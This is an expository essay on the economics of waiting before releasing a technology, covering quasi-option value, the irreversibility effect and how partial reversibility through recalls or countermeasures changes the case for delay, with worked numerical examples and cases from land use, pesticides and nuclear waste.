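# Partly Reversible Technology Releases and the Case for Waiting

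## Why can it pay to wait before releasing a technology?

Releasing a technology means making it available beyond its developers' control, wholly or in stages. A drug company does this when it puts a medicine on the market, a seed firm when it sells a new crop variety, and an AI developer when it lets anyone download a model. The people who decide on a release usually know less about its harms than they will a few years later. People therefore often argue that it is better to wait, because nobody can undo a release and better information is coming.

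Economists worked out the argument for waiting in the 1970s, for dams and for roads through wilderness, precisely enough to quantify it. They assumed the decision was permanent. Many technology releases are partly reversible, because a recall or a countermeasure can undo some of the harm at a cost. This weakens the argument, and by how much depends on how it works when the decision is permanent.

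### Wild land

In the 1960s and 1970s the United States argued over a proposal to dam the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon. Opponents feared the permanent loss of two billion years of natural history recorded on the canyon walls. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalled that he and his fellow economist John Krutilla suggested such decisions should take permanence into account, and held that some uses of land are plainly harder to undo than others. Some colleagues objected that everything is irreversible because time does not run backwards, and others that nothing is, because enough money and engineering can restore a landscape or supply a substitute. But demolishing a dam does not bring the valley back, because sediment has built up behind it and the waterlogged banks may have slid into the reservoir.

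Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the standard version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, which is permanent, or leave it wild and decide again in a second period. The planner does not yet know what the land will be worth if left wild, but will know more by the second period.

Waiting can reveal large, unexpected benefits. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes a wild perennial relative of corn found in a remote mountain area of Mexico, on land due for development. If breeders could cross it with farmed corn, growers would no longer need to prepare the ground and reseed every year. That work cost about $150 per hectare on some 28 million hectares in the United States, so the saving might come to $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly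 conjectural, but no cost-benefit study could have included it before the plant was found.

Analysts used to replace an uncertain future value with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of them did so, himself included. But a planner who waits will not have to act on the average. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual for government analysts, gives the example of a forest. If the planner waits and learns that the forest is very valuable, they will preserve it, for a total benefit of 320 rather than the 140 from clearing it. If it turns out to be worth little, they will clear it, for 140 rather than 60. They have this choice only if the forest is still standing. An analyst who overlooks this understates the advantage of preservation, and a planner who follows that analyst's advice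 develops too readily.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, recounts that Claude Henry spent the 1970s writing theory for leading journals while making detailed case studies of environmental decisions. When some actions are permanent and more information is expected, the prospect of that information favours the action that keeps the choice open. Henry called this result the irreversibility effect, a name still used. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. The result holds even for a planner who is not cautious and cares only about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

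### A technology in two periods

Much the same reasoning applies to technology as to land. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) applied it to risk regulation in general, arguing that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

In a simple example, releasing a technology now brings a benefit of 4 in the first period. In the second period, the technology proves either good, with probability 0.9, and brings a benefit of 20, or harmful, with probability 0.1, and brings a loss of 100. Everyone learns which it is at the start of the second period, whether or not the release has happened. There is no discounting, so a benefit counts the same in either period. An unreleased technology brings neither benefit nor harm.

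| Choice | First period | Second period if good (0.9) | Second period if harmful (0.1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4 | 20 | −100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0 | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 4 + 18 − 10 = 12. This is more than zero, so the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, which compares releasing with doing nothing. Waiting is worth 18, because the planner gets the 20 if the technology is good and cancels the release if it is not.

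The gap of 6 is the expected loss of 10 that waiting avoids (a one-in-ten chance of losing 100) minus the certain benefit of 4 that an immediate release would have brought in the first period. Bernanke (1980) stated the corresponding rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*: a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here the information is worth 10 and waiting gives up only 4, so the rule favors waiting.

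The benefit of 20 does not affect this comparison, because a planner who waits still collects it whenever the technology is good. A developer who points to the great good that a technology will eventually do has therefore given a reason to release it at some time, but not to release it today. Only the benefit lost by waiting counts against delay.

The argument needs three conditions together, and the example shows what happens when any of them is missing.

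- **Uncertainty.** If the planner already knew that the technology was good, releasing at once would bring 24 and waiting only 20. If the planner knew that it was harmful, there would be nothing to wait for.
- **Expected learning.** If the second period brought no news, the planner would face the same gamble one period later and would have lost 4 by the delay, ending with 8 in place of 12. Ignorance alone is no reason to wait. There has to be some prospect of curing it.
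- **Irreversibility.** If the planner could undo a harmful release at once and for nothing, releasing first would be the better course.

### What the quasi-option value measures

In the example, waiting is worth 18 with the prospect of learning and 8 without it, so the quasi-option value is 10. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain how an analyst could use this number. An analyst who works only with averages compares 12 for releasing now with 8 for waiting, and chooses to release. Subtracting a "shadow tax" of 10 from the value of releasing changes the comparison to 2 against 8, which leads to the right decision, to wait. They add that the tax corrects a calculation that left out the planner's ability to learn, and is not a separate kind of benefit. A planner who sets out the full sequence of choices from the start does not need it.

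Investment theorists use a different concept of option value, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes from quasi-option value in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who waits (10 in the example), while the investment theorists' option value is how much the chance to wait adds to the value of the best now-or-never choice (18 − 12 = 6). The terms are not used consistently. Fisher treated the two as equivalent in 1997, and the OECD manual uses the name "quasi-option value" for a formula that gives the 6.

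### When waiting loses

These arguments do not support a general rule in favour of delay. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote against their critics, Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which a planner then weighs against the costs as usual. If *p* is the probability of harm, *L* the loss and *b* the first-period benefit, waiting beats immediate release by *pL* − *b*. Immediate release is therefore better whenever *b* is greater than *pL*.

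With a loss of 100 and a first-period benefit of 4, the planner should release at once if the chance of harm is below 4 percent, even though the release is permanent and the planner will soon learn whether the technology is harmful. Between 4 and 20 percent, an immediate release passes the ordinary test, but waiting would be better. Above 20 percent, the release fails even the ordinary test. The example's 10 percent chance of harm lies well inside the middle range.

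The first-period benefit can also be much larger than 4. If it were 12, as it might be for a vaccine during an epidemic, releasing now would be worth 20, while waiting would still be worth 18. Deaths from lack of treatment during the delay are also permanent losses. The OECD manual describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Money sunk into cutting emissions may prove wasted, which is a reason to postpone the cuts, but warming continues in the meantime and may itself be irreversible. Irreversibility therefore gives little guidance until the permanent losses from both acting and waiting have been counted.

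Little is known about how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD manual found only a handful of estimates, and their results differ. A 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, by Bulte and colleagues, concluded that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water now, and what they would pay if they could first spend a year learning more about it. The chance to learn accounted for more than 75 percent of the average sum people would pay, but this figure rests on stated intentions in a small survey. The evidence for technologies is thinner. The manual cites one study, by Wesseler in 2000, which suggested a positive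 value for postponing genetically modified crops in Europe.

The irreversibility effect also has limits. The argument for it holds in the example, where the planner releases everything or nothing, but real planners can often develop part of a tract, or release a technology to some users first. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proved that the effect survives in a two-period model where each further acre brings a smaller gain. In that model, a planner who expects to learn develops less at the start than one who doesn't, provided that some possible discovery would make the planner regret the larger amount. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. However, it fails when people are very unwilling to accept a lower standard of living in one period for a higher one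 in another.

### Pauses, conditional prohibitions and bans

A government that wants to wait can use several kinds of prohibition. A pause ends on a set date unless the government renews it. A conditional prohibition has no end date, and the government lifts it when the technology meets a stated test. A ban has no end date or test, and the government intends it to be permanent.

In the example, a one-period pause and a conditional prohibition do equally well. The truth arrives on schedule, so the government can let the pause lapse or declare the test met if the technology is good, and otherwise keep the prohibition in force. Either instrument is worth 18. (They come apart when the information is late or ambiguous, because a pause then ends by default and a conditional prohibition continues by default.)

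A ban is worth 0, which is less than waiting and less than the 12 from releasing at once, even with the full risk of harm. The whole advantage of waiting is that the technology can still be released later, and a ban removes that option. The OECD manual makes the same point about forests. As long as clearing the land might turn out to be the better use, waiting always beats a commitment to preserve it forever. "We do not know enough yet" is therefore an argument for a pause or a conditional prohibition rather than a ban. Justifying a ban on grounds of expected value would require showing that no likely discovery could make the release worthwhile, or that a government that merely waits would release the technology even if the news were bad.

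### The loss that nobody can reduce

An immediate decision has to clear an extra hurdle, which Graham-Tomasi describes as the expected loss in those outcomes where the planner would reverse the decision if that were possible. In the example, the only such outcome is that the technology proves harmful, so the hurdle is a tenth of 100, which counts 10 in favour of waiting. This figure is right only if nobody can reduce the loss of 100 after a harmful release. The example assumes that although the planner learns the truth at the start of the second period, before the loss occurs, nobody can recall the technology, stop it from spreading, or develop an antidote or a defence. The OECD manual notes that in practice "there are many gradations of irreversibility", and a cleared forest may grow back as a different forest.

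## What does it mean for a release to be partly reversible?

A release has several effects, and people may be able to undo only some of them. Suppose a company sells a garden pesticide that turns out to seep into groundwater. The company can recall unsold and half-used cans within a few weeks, but gardeners who rely on the spray may keep using hoarded stock or a similar product from abroad. The groundwater stays contaminated for years, even after the recall. Another firm can also make the pesticide, because the formula is in a published patent.

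There are four things to reverse in a release: the copies in circulation, the practice of using them, the harm already done, and the knowledge of how to make more. A recall takes copies out of use. Suppression keeps people from continuing to make, spread or use them. A countermeasure, such as a well filter that removes a pesticide from drinking water, reduces the harm without removing its source. None of these erases the knowledge of how to make more copies, although suppression can stop people from acting on it.

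A release is partly reversible when people can undo its effects in part, at a cost, after a delay or with some chance of failure. The pesticide is an example. The company can recall the cans, but the water is ruined, so calling the release either reversible or irreversible would leave out important facts.

### Stopping a technology and undoing its effects

In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) argued that a technology is reversible only if people can stop its further development and use and can undo its unwanted consequences. These conditions matter beyond nuclear power because laboratory tests cannot reveal everything that will happen once people use a technology outside the laboratory. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has therefore argued that introducing a technology amounts to an experiment on society. The people running that experiment may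 learn that it should end, and they then need a way to stop it and clean up.

A country can meet one condition without the other. In the United States, stricter safety rules raised the cost of nuclear plants in the 1970s, new environmental laws gave opponents a way to contest them, and private investors lost interest. By the end of the decade, expansion had nearly stopped. But the spent fuel that plants had already produced remained, and in 2011 the Obama administration gave up on the one site where the government still planned to bury it. France went through what Bergen calls a partial reversal. In the 1960s and 1970s, the national electricity company took over reactor construction from the atomic energy commission and switched to a different type of reactor, but the nuclear programme continued.

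### Waste that people can retrieve for a while

In a separate article, Bergen applied the two conditions to geological disposal, the plan to bury the most radioactive waste deep underground. Engineers would seal the waste in canisters, pack clay around them and leave them in stable rock for many thousands of years, so that no later generation would have to look after the waste.

Planners have nonetheless allowed for changing course. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a four-year project on reversibility and retrievability. In its framework, reversibility means that governments build a repository in steps they can reconsider, and retrievability means that workers can recover waste packages from the tunnels. Reversing a decision and recovering waste both become harder as workers backfill and seal the tunnels, and neither is realistic once the repository closes, perhaps 100 years after the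 first waste goes in.

The NEA wants nuclear waste to be retrievable mostly because of what might happen later. Future generations might want the uranium and plutonium as fuel, new technology might make the waste less harmful, or the repository might perform worse than expected. Bergen discusses the sociologist Yannick Barthe's objection that these possibilities become more likely over time, while the waste becomes harder to retrieve. A recall of any technology can fail for the same reason. If a company can trace its customers for only a year, but the harm takes five years to appear, a recall is of little use.

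Bergen found that geological disposal fails the first condition, at least in the United States, because the government could not easily switch to anything else. A National Research Council committee recommended burial in 1957. Officials kept to that plan after dropping a first site at Lyons, Kansas, in the early 1970s, after studying the seabed, polar ice and outer space as alternatives, and after the Yucca Mountain project in Nevada failed. Each decision would have been somewhat hard to undo, and together they left little money or attention for other solutions. This is called lock-in. It usually affects technologies in wide use, but here it happened even though no repository for civilian waste was operating.

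The evidence for lock-in is only suggestive. We would also expect governments to stick with burial for decades if it were simply the best option, and Bergen admits that nobody can prove what they would have done if a better one had been available. Bergen replies that alternatives are scarce partly because of the early commitment to burial.

On the second condition, Bergen ranks four ways of dealing with unwanted consequences by how close they come to truly undoing them:

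1. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets natural processes repair the damage.
2. Reconstruction removes the source and actively rebuilds the earlier state.
3. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it.
4. Compensation pays the victims.

Geological disposal contains nuclear waste so thoroughly that it gets in the way of any better solution. Partitioning and transmutation, a technique under development, could in theory cut the lifetime of the waste to between 500 and 1,000 years. But by the time it is ready for large-scale use, the repositories may be closed and much of the waste fixed in glass or concrete. Bergen therefore judges geological disposal "practically irreversible", despite the provisions for retrieval. Those provisions may even have strengthened the lock-in, because people have less reason to look for another plan when the current one meets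 its critics' demands.

If the two conditions were a pass-or-fail test, nearly all technologies would fail, because few leave nothing behind. Bergen's thesis concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. It is more useful to treat each condition as a scale.

### Degrees of reversibility

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defined a system as reversible to the extent that people can maintain or restore its function. Reversibility runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. In the month after its launch, the pesticide is near the flexible end, since few people own a can and rival products are still on sale. Ten years later, the rivals have gone out of business and gardeners have chosen their plants with the spray in mind, so changing course is possible but expensive.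 If people have also forgotten the rivals' methods, gardeners may be unable to return to the old way of gardening.

Verbruggen names three variables that determine where a change falls on this scale. The first two are the duration of its impact and the revoking cost, which is the cost of undoing it and varies with time. The third is substitutability, or how far something else can replace what people have lost. This depends on whether they value the thing itself or only what it does. If a spring is lost, a clean piped supply can replace it for a household that only needs drinking water, but not for villagers who hold the spring sacred. Analysts have to settle this question before they can estimate the revoking cost, because they need to know what would count as success. Verbruggen considers cost-benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions, but thinks it works poorly for complex ones, where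 many of the trade-offs are not about money.

How reversible a release is also depends on who would have to undo the damage. A water company with a contaminated well can drill another, but a village without savings may be unable to do so unless the government pays. If the government does pay, it will have less to spend on the next mishap. An analyst who asks only whether the damage is repairable in principle will tend to call the contamination reversible in both cases, even if the village can't afford the repair.

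The meaning of "irreversible" varies between fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asked what each applies to and whether it only describes a change or partly evaluates it. In thermodynamics, almost every real process is irreversible, which is not in itself bad. A doctor who calls an injury irreversible means that the patient will not recover, which is bad. For economists, an investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot get the money back. Releasing the pesticide is irreversible in the physicist's sense once someone sprays it, in the doctor's sense only if it leaves someone with lasting damage, and in the economist's sense if the company cannot resell its factory.

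Writers seldom explain which sense they intend. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found 91 scientific articles that dealt substantially with one or both concepts, and about three-quarters of them gave no definition. Some authors used "irreversible" categorically, for changes that can never be undone, such as extinction. Others used it relative to a timescale, so that the loss of an ice sheet could be irreversible for human purposes but reversible over geological time. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and 38 percent of those articles contained a warning, which suggests that authors often choose "irreversible" to convey alarm. Buhr and colleagues also observe that calling an effect irreversible can reflect a decision that it is too costly to reverse. They advise authors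 to state the period and area they mean.

Their review covers environmental science, not technology, but the confusion extends beyond that field. *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* describes how people involved in disarmament have given "irreversibility" different and sometimes conflicting meanings.

### Is everything irreversible, or nothing?

One objection to the idea of irreversibility is that everything is irreversible, because time passes. The opposite objection is that nothing is, because enough money can restore or replace what people have lost.

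Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts that the first objection is true in a sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska means five years without the oil. But whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, since the tennis player can usually do the work tomorrow. The objection applies equally to releasing a technology and to holding it back, so it favours neither. The decision should depend on whether a later state of affairs can replace the one that people have lost.

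The second objection is right about many cases. People can replant forests and clean up polluted land, and Sunstein suggests that it is often more useful to ask what reversal would cost than whether it is possible. But reversal may cost more than it is worth. If cleaning an aquifer costs 80 and prevents harm worth 50, a sensible planner leaves it dirty, and the harm continues as if cleaning were impossible. No amount of money can reverse some other losses, such as the deaths of people killed by a pollutant. Others are hard to measure in money. On Sunstein's account, people who call the loss of a species irreversible mean that the species is unique and that they do not value it the way they value money. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if the available repair is not enough.

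Both objections therefore depend on what counts as making good a loss. A substitute can count, provided that the people who suffered the loss accept it. A new well reduces the harm because it gives the villagers water again, though drilling it costs money. Compensation alone does not reduce the harm. If the pesticide company pays the villagers 30, they are better off by 30, the company is worse off by 30, and the water is still contaminated. The payment may be just, but it only moves the loss from one party to another. If the villagers spend the 30 on a well, the well reverses the harm at a cost of 30. Bergen similarly urges caution about any claim that compensation makes a technology more reversible.

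### Measuring partial reversal

Four quantities describe how reversible a release is: the cost of reversing it, the share of the harm that reversal removes, the delay before reversal takes effect, and the chance that it works.

*Reversal Costs* (Mielniczuk and Pi, 2016) uses "reversal cost" to mean the cost of undoing a decision. For a technology, the reversal cost (*c*) is whatever people must spend to undo the release once it proves harmful. For the pesticide, this includes refunds, inspections and new wells. The cost should also include any damage the reversal itself does. The United States gave up commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in 1977, largely for fear that the plutonium it yields would help spread nuclear weapons. As a result, Bergen notes, the country had to plan for a larger quantity of high-level waste, which would also stay radioactive for much longer.

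The recoverable share (*ρ*) is the fraction of the harm that reversal removes. It depends partly on delay. Suppose the pesticide, if harmful, does damage of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all, the same loss as in the two-period example. The company needs three years to notice the problem, accept the evidence and complete a recall. By then damage of 30 has occurred, which the recall does not undo. Because the recall misses some cans, it prevents only 80 percent of the later damage. It also has a one-in-four chance of failing altogether, perhaps because a court blocks it.

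| What the recall is like | Harm removed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Immediate, complete and certain | 100 |
| Three years late | 70 |
| Three years late, prevents 80 percent of later damage | 56 |
| The same, with a three-in-four chance of success | 42 on average |

The recoverable share is thus 0.56 if the recall succeeds, and averages 0.42 once the chance of failure is included. The company may have to pay much of the reversal cost even if the recall fails. If the recall is the best response available, the unrecoverable loss (*U*) is the remaining harm plus the cost of the attempt.

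All of these quantities can change after the release. With each year that gardeners use the pesticide, the company has more cans to trace, more of the harm has happened, and more people have a reason to oppose a recall. A later reversal is therefore likely to cost more, undo less of the harm, and have a higher chance of failing.

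## How much of the value of waiting survives if a release can be undone at a cost?

In the two-period example, waiting won because nobody could reduce the loss of 100. Suppose now that people can. Everyone still learns at the start of the second period whether the technology is good or harmful, and the news comes whether or not anyone has released it. (Some harms come to light only through use, which changes the comparison and needs its own treatment.) If the planner has released the technology and it proves harmful, there is now a choice. The planner can leave it in place and bear the whole loss *L*, or pay the reversal cost *c*, remove a share *ρ* of the harm and bear the rest. A sensible planner takes the cheaper course, so the unrecoverable loss is

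*U* = min{*L*, *c* + (1 − *ρ*)*L*}.

If a release causes a loss of 100, a recall that costs 10 and removes 80 percent of the harm leaves an unrecoverable loss *U* of 10 + 20 = 30. If the loss were only 12, the same recall would cost 10 to prevent 9.6 of harm, so it would not be worthwhile and *U* would be the full 12.

### The waiting rule

As before, *b* is the first-period benefit and *p* the probability of harm. Let *G* be the second-period benefit if the technology is good. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the second period. It equals 1 if there is no discounting. The two choices are then worth:

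- Release now: *b* + *δ*(1 − *p*)*G* − *δpU*
- Wait: *δ*(1 − *p*)*G*

The good outcome again does not affect the comparison, and waiting is better exactly when *b* is less than *δpU*. This is the earlier rule with *U* in place of *L* and discounting added.

In the example, a permanent release was worth 12 and waiting was worth 18. If the planner can carry out the recall just described, releasing now is worth 4 + 18 − 3 = 19, and waiting is still worth 18. Releasing now is therefore the better choice, even though nearly a third of the loss remains after a recall.

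The break-even value of *U* is 40, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 4, which equals the first-period benefit. A recall that costs 10 must therefore remove at least 70 percent of the harm. If it removes 80 percent, it can cost up to 20.

Reliability matters as much as coverage. Suppose the recall works only half the time, and the planner has to pay for it either way. On average it removes 40 percent of the harm, *U* is 70, and releasing now is worth 15, so waiting is again the better choice. Releasing immediately would be justified only if the recall succeeded seven times in eight. The garden pesticide's recall removed 42 percent of the harm on average. If it costs 10, the unrecoverable loss is 68, and the company should wait.

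| Version of the example | *L* | Share of harm removed, on average | *U* | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent release | 100 | 0 | 100 | 12 | 18 |
| Recall that always works | 100 | 80% | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| Recall that works half the time | 100 | 40% | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| The pesticide's recall | 100 | 42% | 68 | 15.2 | 18 |
| Catastrophic loss, recall that always works | 10,000 | 80% | 2,010 | −179 | 18 |
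| Catastrophic loss, near-perfect recall | 10,000 | 99.7% | 40 | 18 | 18 |

Recall also changes which technologies the argument for waiting applies to. When a release was permanent, an immediate release passed the ordinary cost-benefit test but waiting was better if the chance of harm was between 4 and 20 percent. With recall and an unrecoverable loss of 30, that range runs from about 13 to 48 percent. Many technologies that the planner should have held back are now safe enough to release at once. But the range is also wider, because recall lets much riskier technologies pass the ordinary test. At a 30 percent chance of harm, for instance, recall makes an immediate release worthwhile by raising its value from −12 to 9, but waiting would be worth 14.

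### What happens to the quasi-option value

With a permanent release, the quasi-option value was 10, and all of it counted in favour of waiting. This is because, as Mäler and Fisher explain in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, a planner who has already developed the land cannot use new information.

If a release can be recalled, learning has value even after the release. A planner who releases the technology and never hears any news expects a payoff of 12. One who will hear the news, and can recall the technology if it is harmful, expects 19. Learning is therefore worth 7 to a planner who has released and 10 to one who has waited, so only the difference of 3 favours waiting. In symbols, this difference is *δpL* − *δp*(*L* − *U*) = *δpU*.

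The quasi-option value, counted this way, is proportional to the unrecoverable loss. Here *U* is 30 percent of *L*, so the quasi-option value falls from 10 to 3. The "shadow tax" that Fisher and Hanemann proposed for analysts who work only with averages also falls to 3. Such an analyst subtracts 3 from the 12 for releasing now, gets 9, which is more than the 8 for waiting without news, and correctly chooses to release.

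When only 30 percent of the quasi-option value remains, the advantage of waiting falls by more than 70 percent, from 6 to −1, because delay still forgoes the full first-period benefit of 4. If the quasi-option value only slightly exceeds the benefit lost by delay, even a poor recall can change the decision.

The quasi-option value equals *δpU* only if the release looks favourable on present information, as it does here. If it looked unfavourable, a planner who expected no news would never release the technology. Learning would then be valuable because it might lead the planner to release a good technology, and its value would depend on *G*. The waiting rule holds in both cases because it compares releasing now with waiting for the news.

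### When the possible loss is very large

If the loss is 10,000 instead, with the same 10 percent chance of harm and the same recall, an immediate release is worth −179. The recall costs 10 and misses 20 percent of the harm, or 2,000, so the unrecoverable loss *U* is 2,010. Releasing now does as well as waiting only if the recoverable share reaches 99.7 percent. At 99 percent, *U* is 110, and releasing now is worth 11 while waiting is worth 18. Anyone who relied on recall to justify this release would therefore need to know how effective the recall is to within a fraction of a percentage point.

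When the potential harm is small, the value of waiting depends heavily on the cost of reversal, but when the harm is very large, it depends almost entirely on how much of the harm can't be undone. Spending more on a recall helps only if it reduces the harm that would otherwise remain.

It is a severe assumption that a loss a hundred times larger is just as likely. If the chance of harm were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the expected loss before any recall would be 10, as in the original example. The recall would cut it to about 2, which is less than the first-period benefit, so the planner should release at once. With a loss of 10,000, waiting is better if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 2,500 for a permanent release, or above about 1 in 500 with the recall. The recall therefore raises the risk a planner should accept fivefold, but this is of little use to a planner who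 cannot tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

### The option to act later and the option to undo

Investment theorists describe the same trade-off in terms of financial options. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell it. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, used both to analyse a firm that is deciding how much equipment to install before it knows how profitable the equipment will be. Once the firm finds out in the second period, it can buy more, perhaps at a higher price than before, or sell some, perhaps at a loss.

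When a firm buys a machine today, it gives up the chance to buy that machine later, which is a call option, and this makes it less willing to invest now. It also gains the chance to sell the machine later, which is a put option, and this makes it more willing. Abel and colleagues show that the correct value of one more machine is its "naive" value, which assumes the firm will never buy or sell again, plus the value of the put minus the value of the call.

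In the release example, the naive value of releasing now is 12. The put adds 7, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the planner will use the recall to cut a loss of 100 to 30. Releasing now is therefore worth 19. The call, which is the expected value of keeping the release for later, is worth 18. Releasing now is better than waiting by 1, but it would be worse by 6 without the put.

Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, argue that the value of waiting comes from the firm's ability to invest later (a call option), not from irreversibility, as people usually assume. Most formal models had assumed both that an investment was wholly permanent and that the firm could wait for free, so nobody could tell which assumption created the value of waiting. Irreversibility removes the firm's ability to undo the investment later (a put option), which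 would have reduced the incentive to wait.

This matters for the common argument that people should wait because they cannot undo a release. Suppose the planner must either release the technology permanently now or never release it. Releasing is worth 12 and refusing is worth 0, so the planner should release, even though the decision is as irreversible as before. If the planner can also recall the technology, it can accept more risk. At a 25 percent chance of harm, the naive value of the release is −6, but the put (the option to recall) adds 17.5, which makes the release worth 11.5. Only a planner who could wait, which has an expected value of 15, should hold back.

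Most cases lie between being free to release at any time and having only one chance to release. Abel and colleagues mention limited land, scarce permits and the entry of rivals as reasons a firm may find it harder to expand later. Suppose that delay reduces the later benefit of a good technology by *e*. Waiting is then better only if *b* + *δ*(1 − *p*)*e* is less than *δpU*. If *e* is 5, that sum is 8.5, so waiting is still better than a permanent release, for which *δpU* is 10, but worse than a release with the half-reliable recall, for which *δpU* is 7. A developer who warns that a rival will take the market is claiming that *e* is large. That may well be true for the developer, but a public planner should not count the loss if the rival would serve customers just as well.

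More uncertainty does not necessarily strengthen the case for waiting either. It makes both the call and the put more valuable, and Abel and colleagues found that the net effect on investment could be positive or negative. In the example, raising the good outcome from 20 to 30 and the loss from 100 to 190 leaves the average unchanged, but the call rises from 18 to 27 and the put from 7 to 14.2. Releasing now is then worth 26.2, slightly less than the 27 from waiting. If a recall removed all the harm for 10, releasing now would be worth 30 and would be the better choice.

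*Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2024) models a similar choice, in which a buyer picks between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality that can be returned for a fee. The model is also meant to apply to firms that try out a new AI system and may want to go back to the old one. The right to return the product makes the buyer do less research before choosing. A low fee leads to an earlier choice, while a high one pushes the buyer towards the familiar product. The buyer also learns faster by using the product, so part of the appeal of buying early is the information gained, not just the right of return.

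### How a recall differs from a resale

A firm that sells a machine usually gets some money back, while a company that recalls a product has to pay. Dixit and Pindyck's analysis can cover both cases because it allows for a negative resale price, as when a firm must pay to restore the land it has used. The option to undo a release at a cost of 10 is still worth having if it prevents harm of 80.

A more important difference arises when the news is very bad. In the model of Abel and colleagues, once conditions are poor enough for the firm to sell, the first investment decision does not depend on how much worse they might get, because the resale price limits the loss. It also does not depend on exactly how good very good news is, because the firm would buy more at the going price. Only the range in between affects the decision, which they call the "Goldilocks principle".

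A recall provides such a floor only if it removes all the harm. If it removes only a fixed share, the remaining loss grows with the size of the harm. In the example, doubling the loss from 100 to 200 raises *U* from 30 to 50, and waiting becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 150. A company that treats its recall plan like a resale price, as a limit on the loss, will therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

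A decision can also become harder to undo over time. Dixit and Pindyck modelled a firm whose equipment loses resale value each year as it becomes obsolete, while the price of new equipment may rise. In one of their cases, demand is volatile, and a unit of capacity costs 3 and resells for 1. If both prices stay fixed, the firm should invest when its measure of demand reaches about 6.6 and sell when it drops to about 0.1. If the resale price falls by 20 percent a year, the investment threshold rises only slightly, to 6.7, while the selling threshold more than doubles, to about 0.25.

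The effect on investment is small because the two levels are so far apart. A firm that has just invested is unlikely to want to sell for a long time, so the put is worth little. This reasoning does not apply to a release with a one-in-ten chance of recall in the next period. If the recoverable share falls from 80 to 60 percent by the time the news arrives, *U* rises from 30 to 50 and the planner should wait.

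The effect on selling applies better to technology releases. A firm whose resale price is falling should sell sooner, while it can still recover some money. Similarly, a company that is losing the ability to recall a product has reason to recall it on weaker evidence than a company that will keep that ability. But in the model, the resale price falls over time whatever the firm does, whereas the spread of a technology may itself make reversal harder.

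### Choosing how much to release

The example allows only two choices, to release or not. Mäler and Fisher show that if a planner can instead choose how much land to develop, and can restore some of it later at a cost, the prospect of better information can lead the planner to develop either more or less at the start. A planner who has held back can use the information, but so can one who has already developed the land, in deciding what to restore. They suggest that this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over climate change is a reason to cut emissions faster or more slowly.

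*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines the irreversibility effect as holding when a planner who expects to learn more makes a first choice at least as close to the most flexible option as a planner who expects to learn less would. The flexible choice is to start small if people can expand a project but not shrink it, and to start large if they can shrink it but not expand it. For example, if a company could withdraw a technology at any time but launch it only while a permit lasts, keeping options open would be a reason to release it.

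### Not knowing whether reversal will work

Often nobody knows in advance whether a release can be reversed. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, studied how much a policymaker should invest under this kind of uncertainty. The policymaker should start lower than in a fully reversible world if the investment might be impossible to reduce later, and higher if it might be impossible to increase. If it might be stuck in both directions, the effect can go either way. Any chance of being stuck later, however small, changes the first choice. Mäler and Fisher reach a similar result for land development. The more likely it is to be permanent, the less of it the planner should undertake, even if the planner doesn't expect to learn more about its value.

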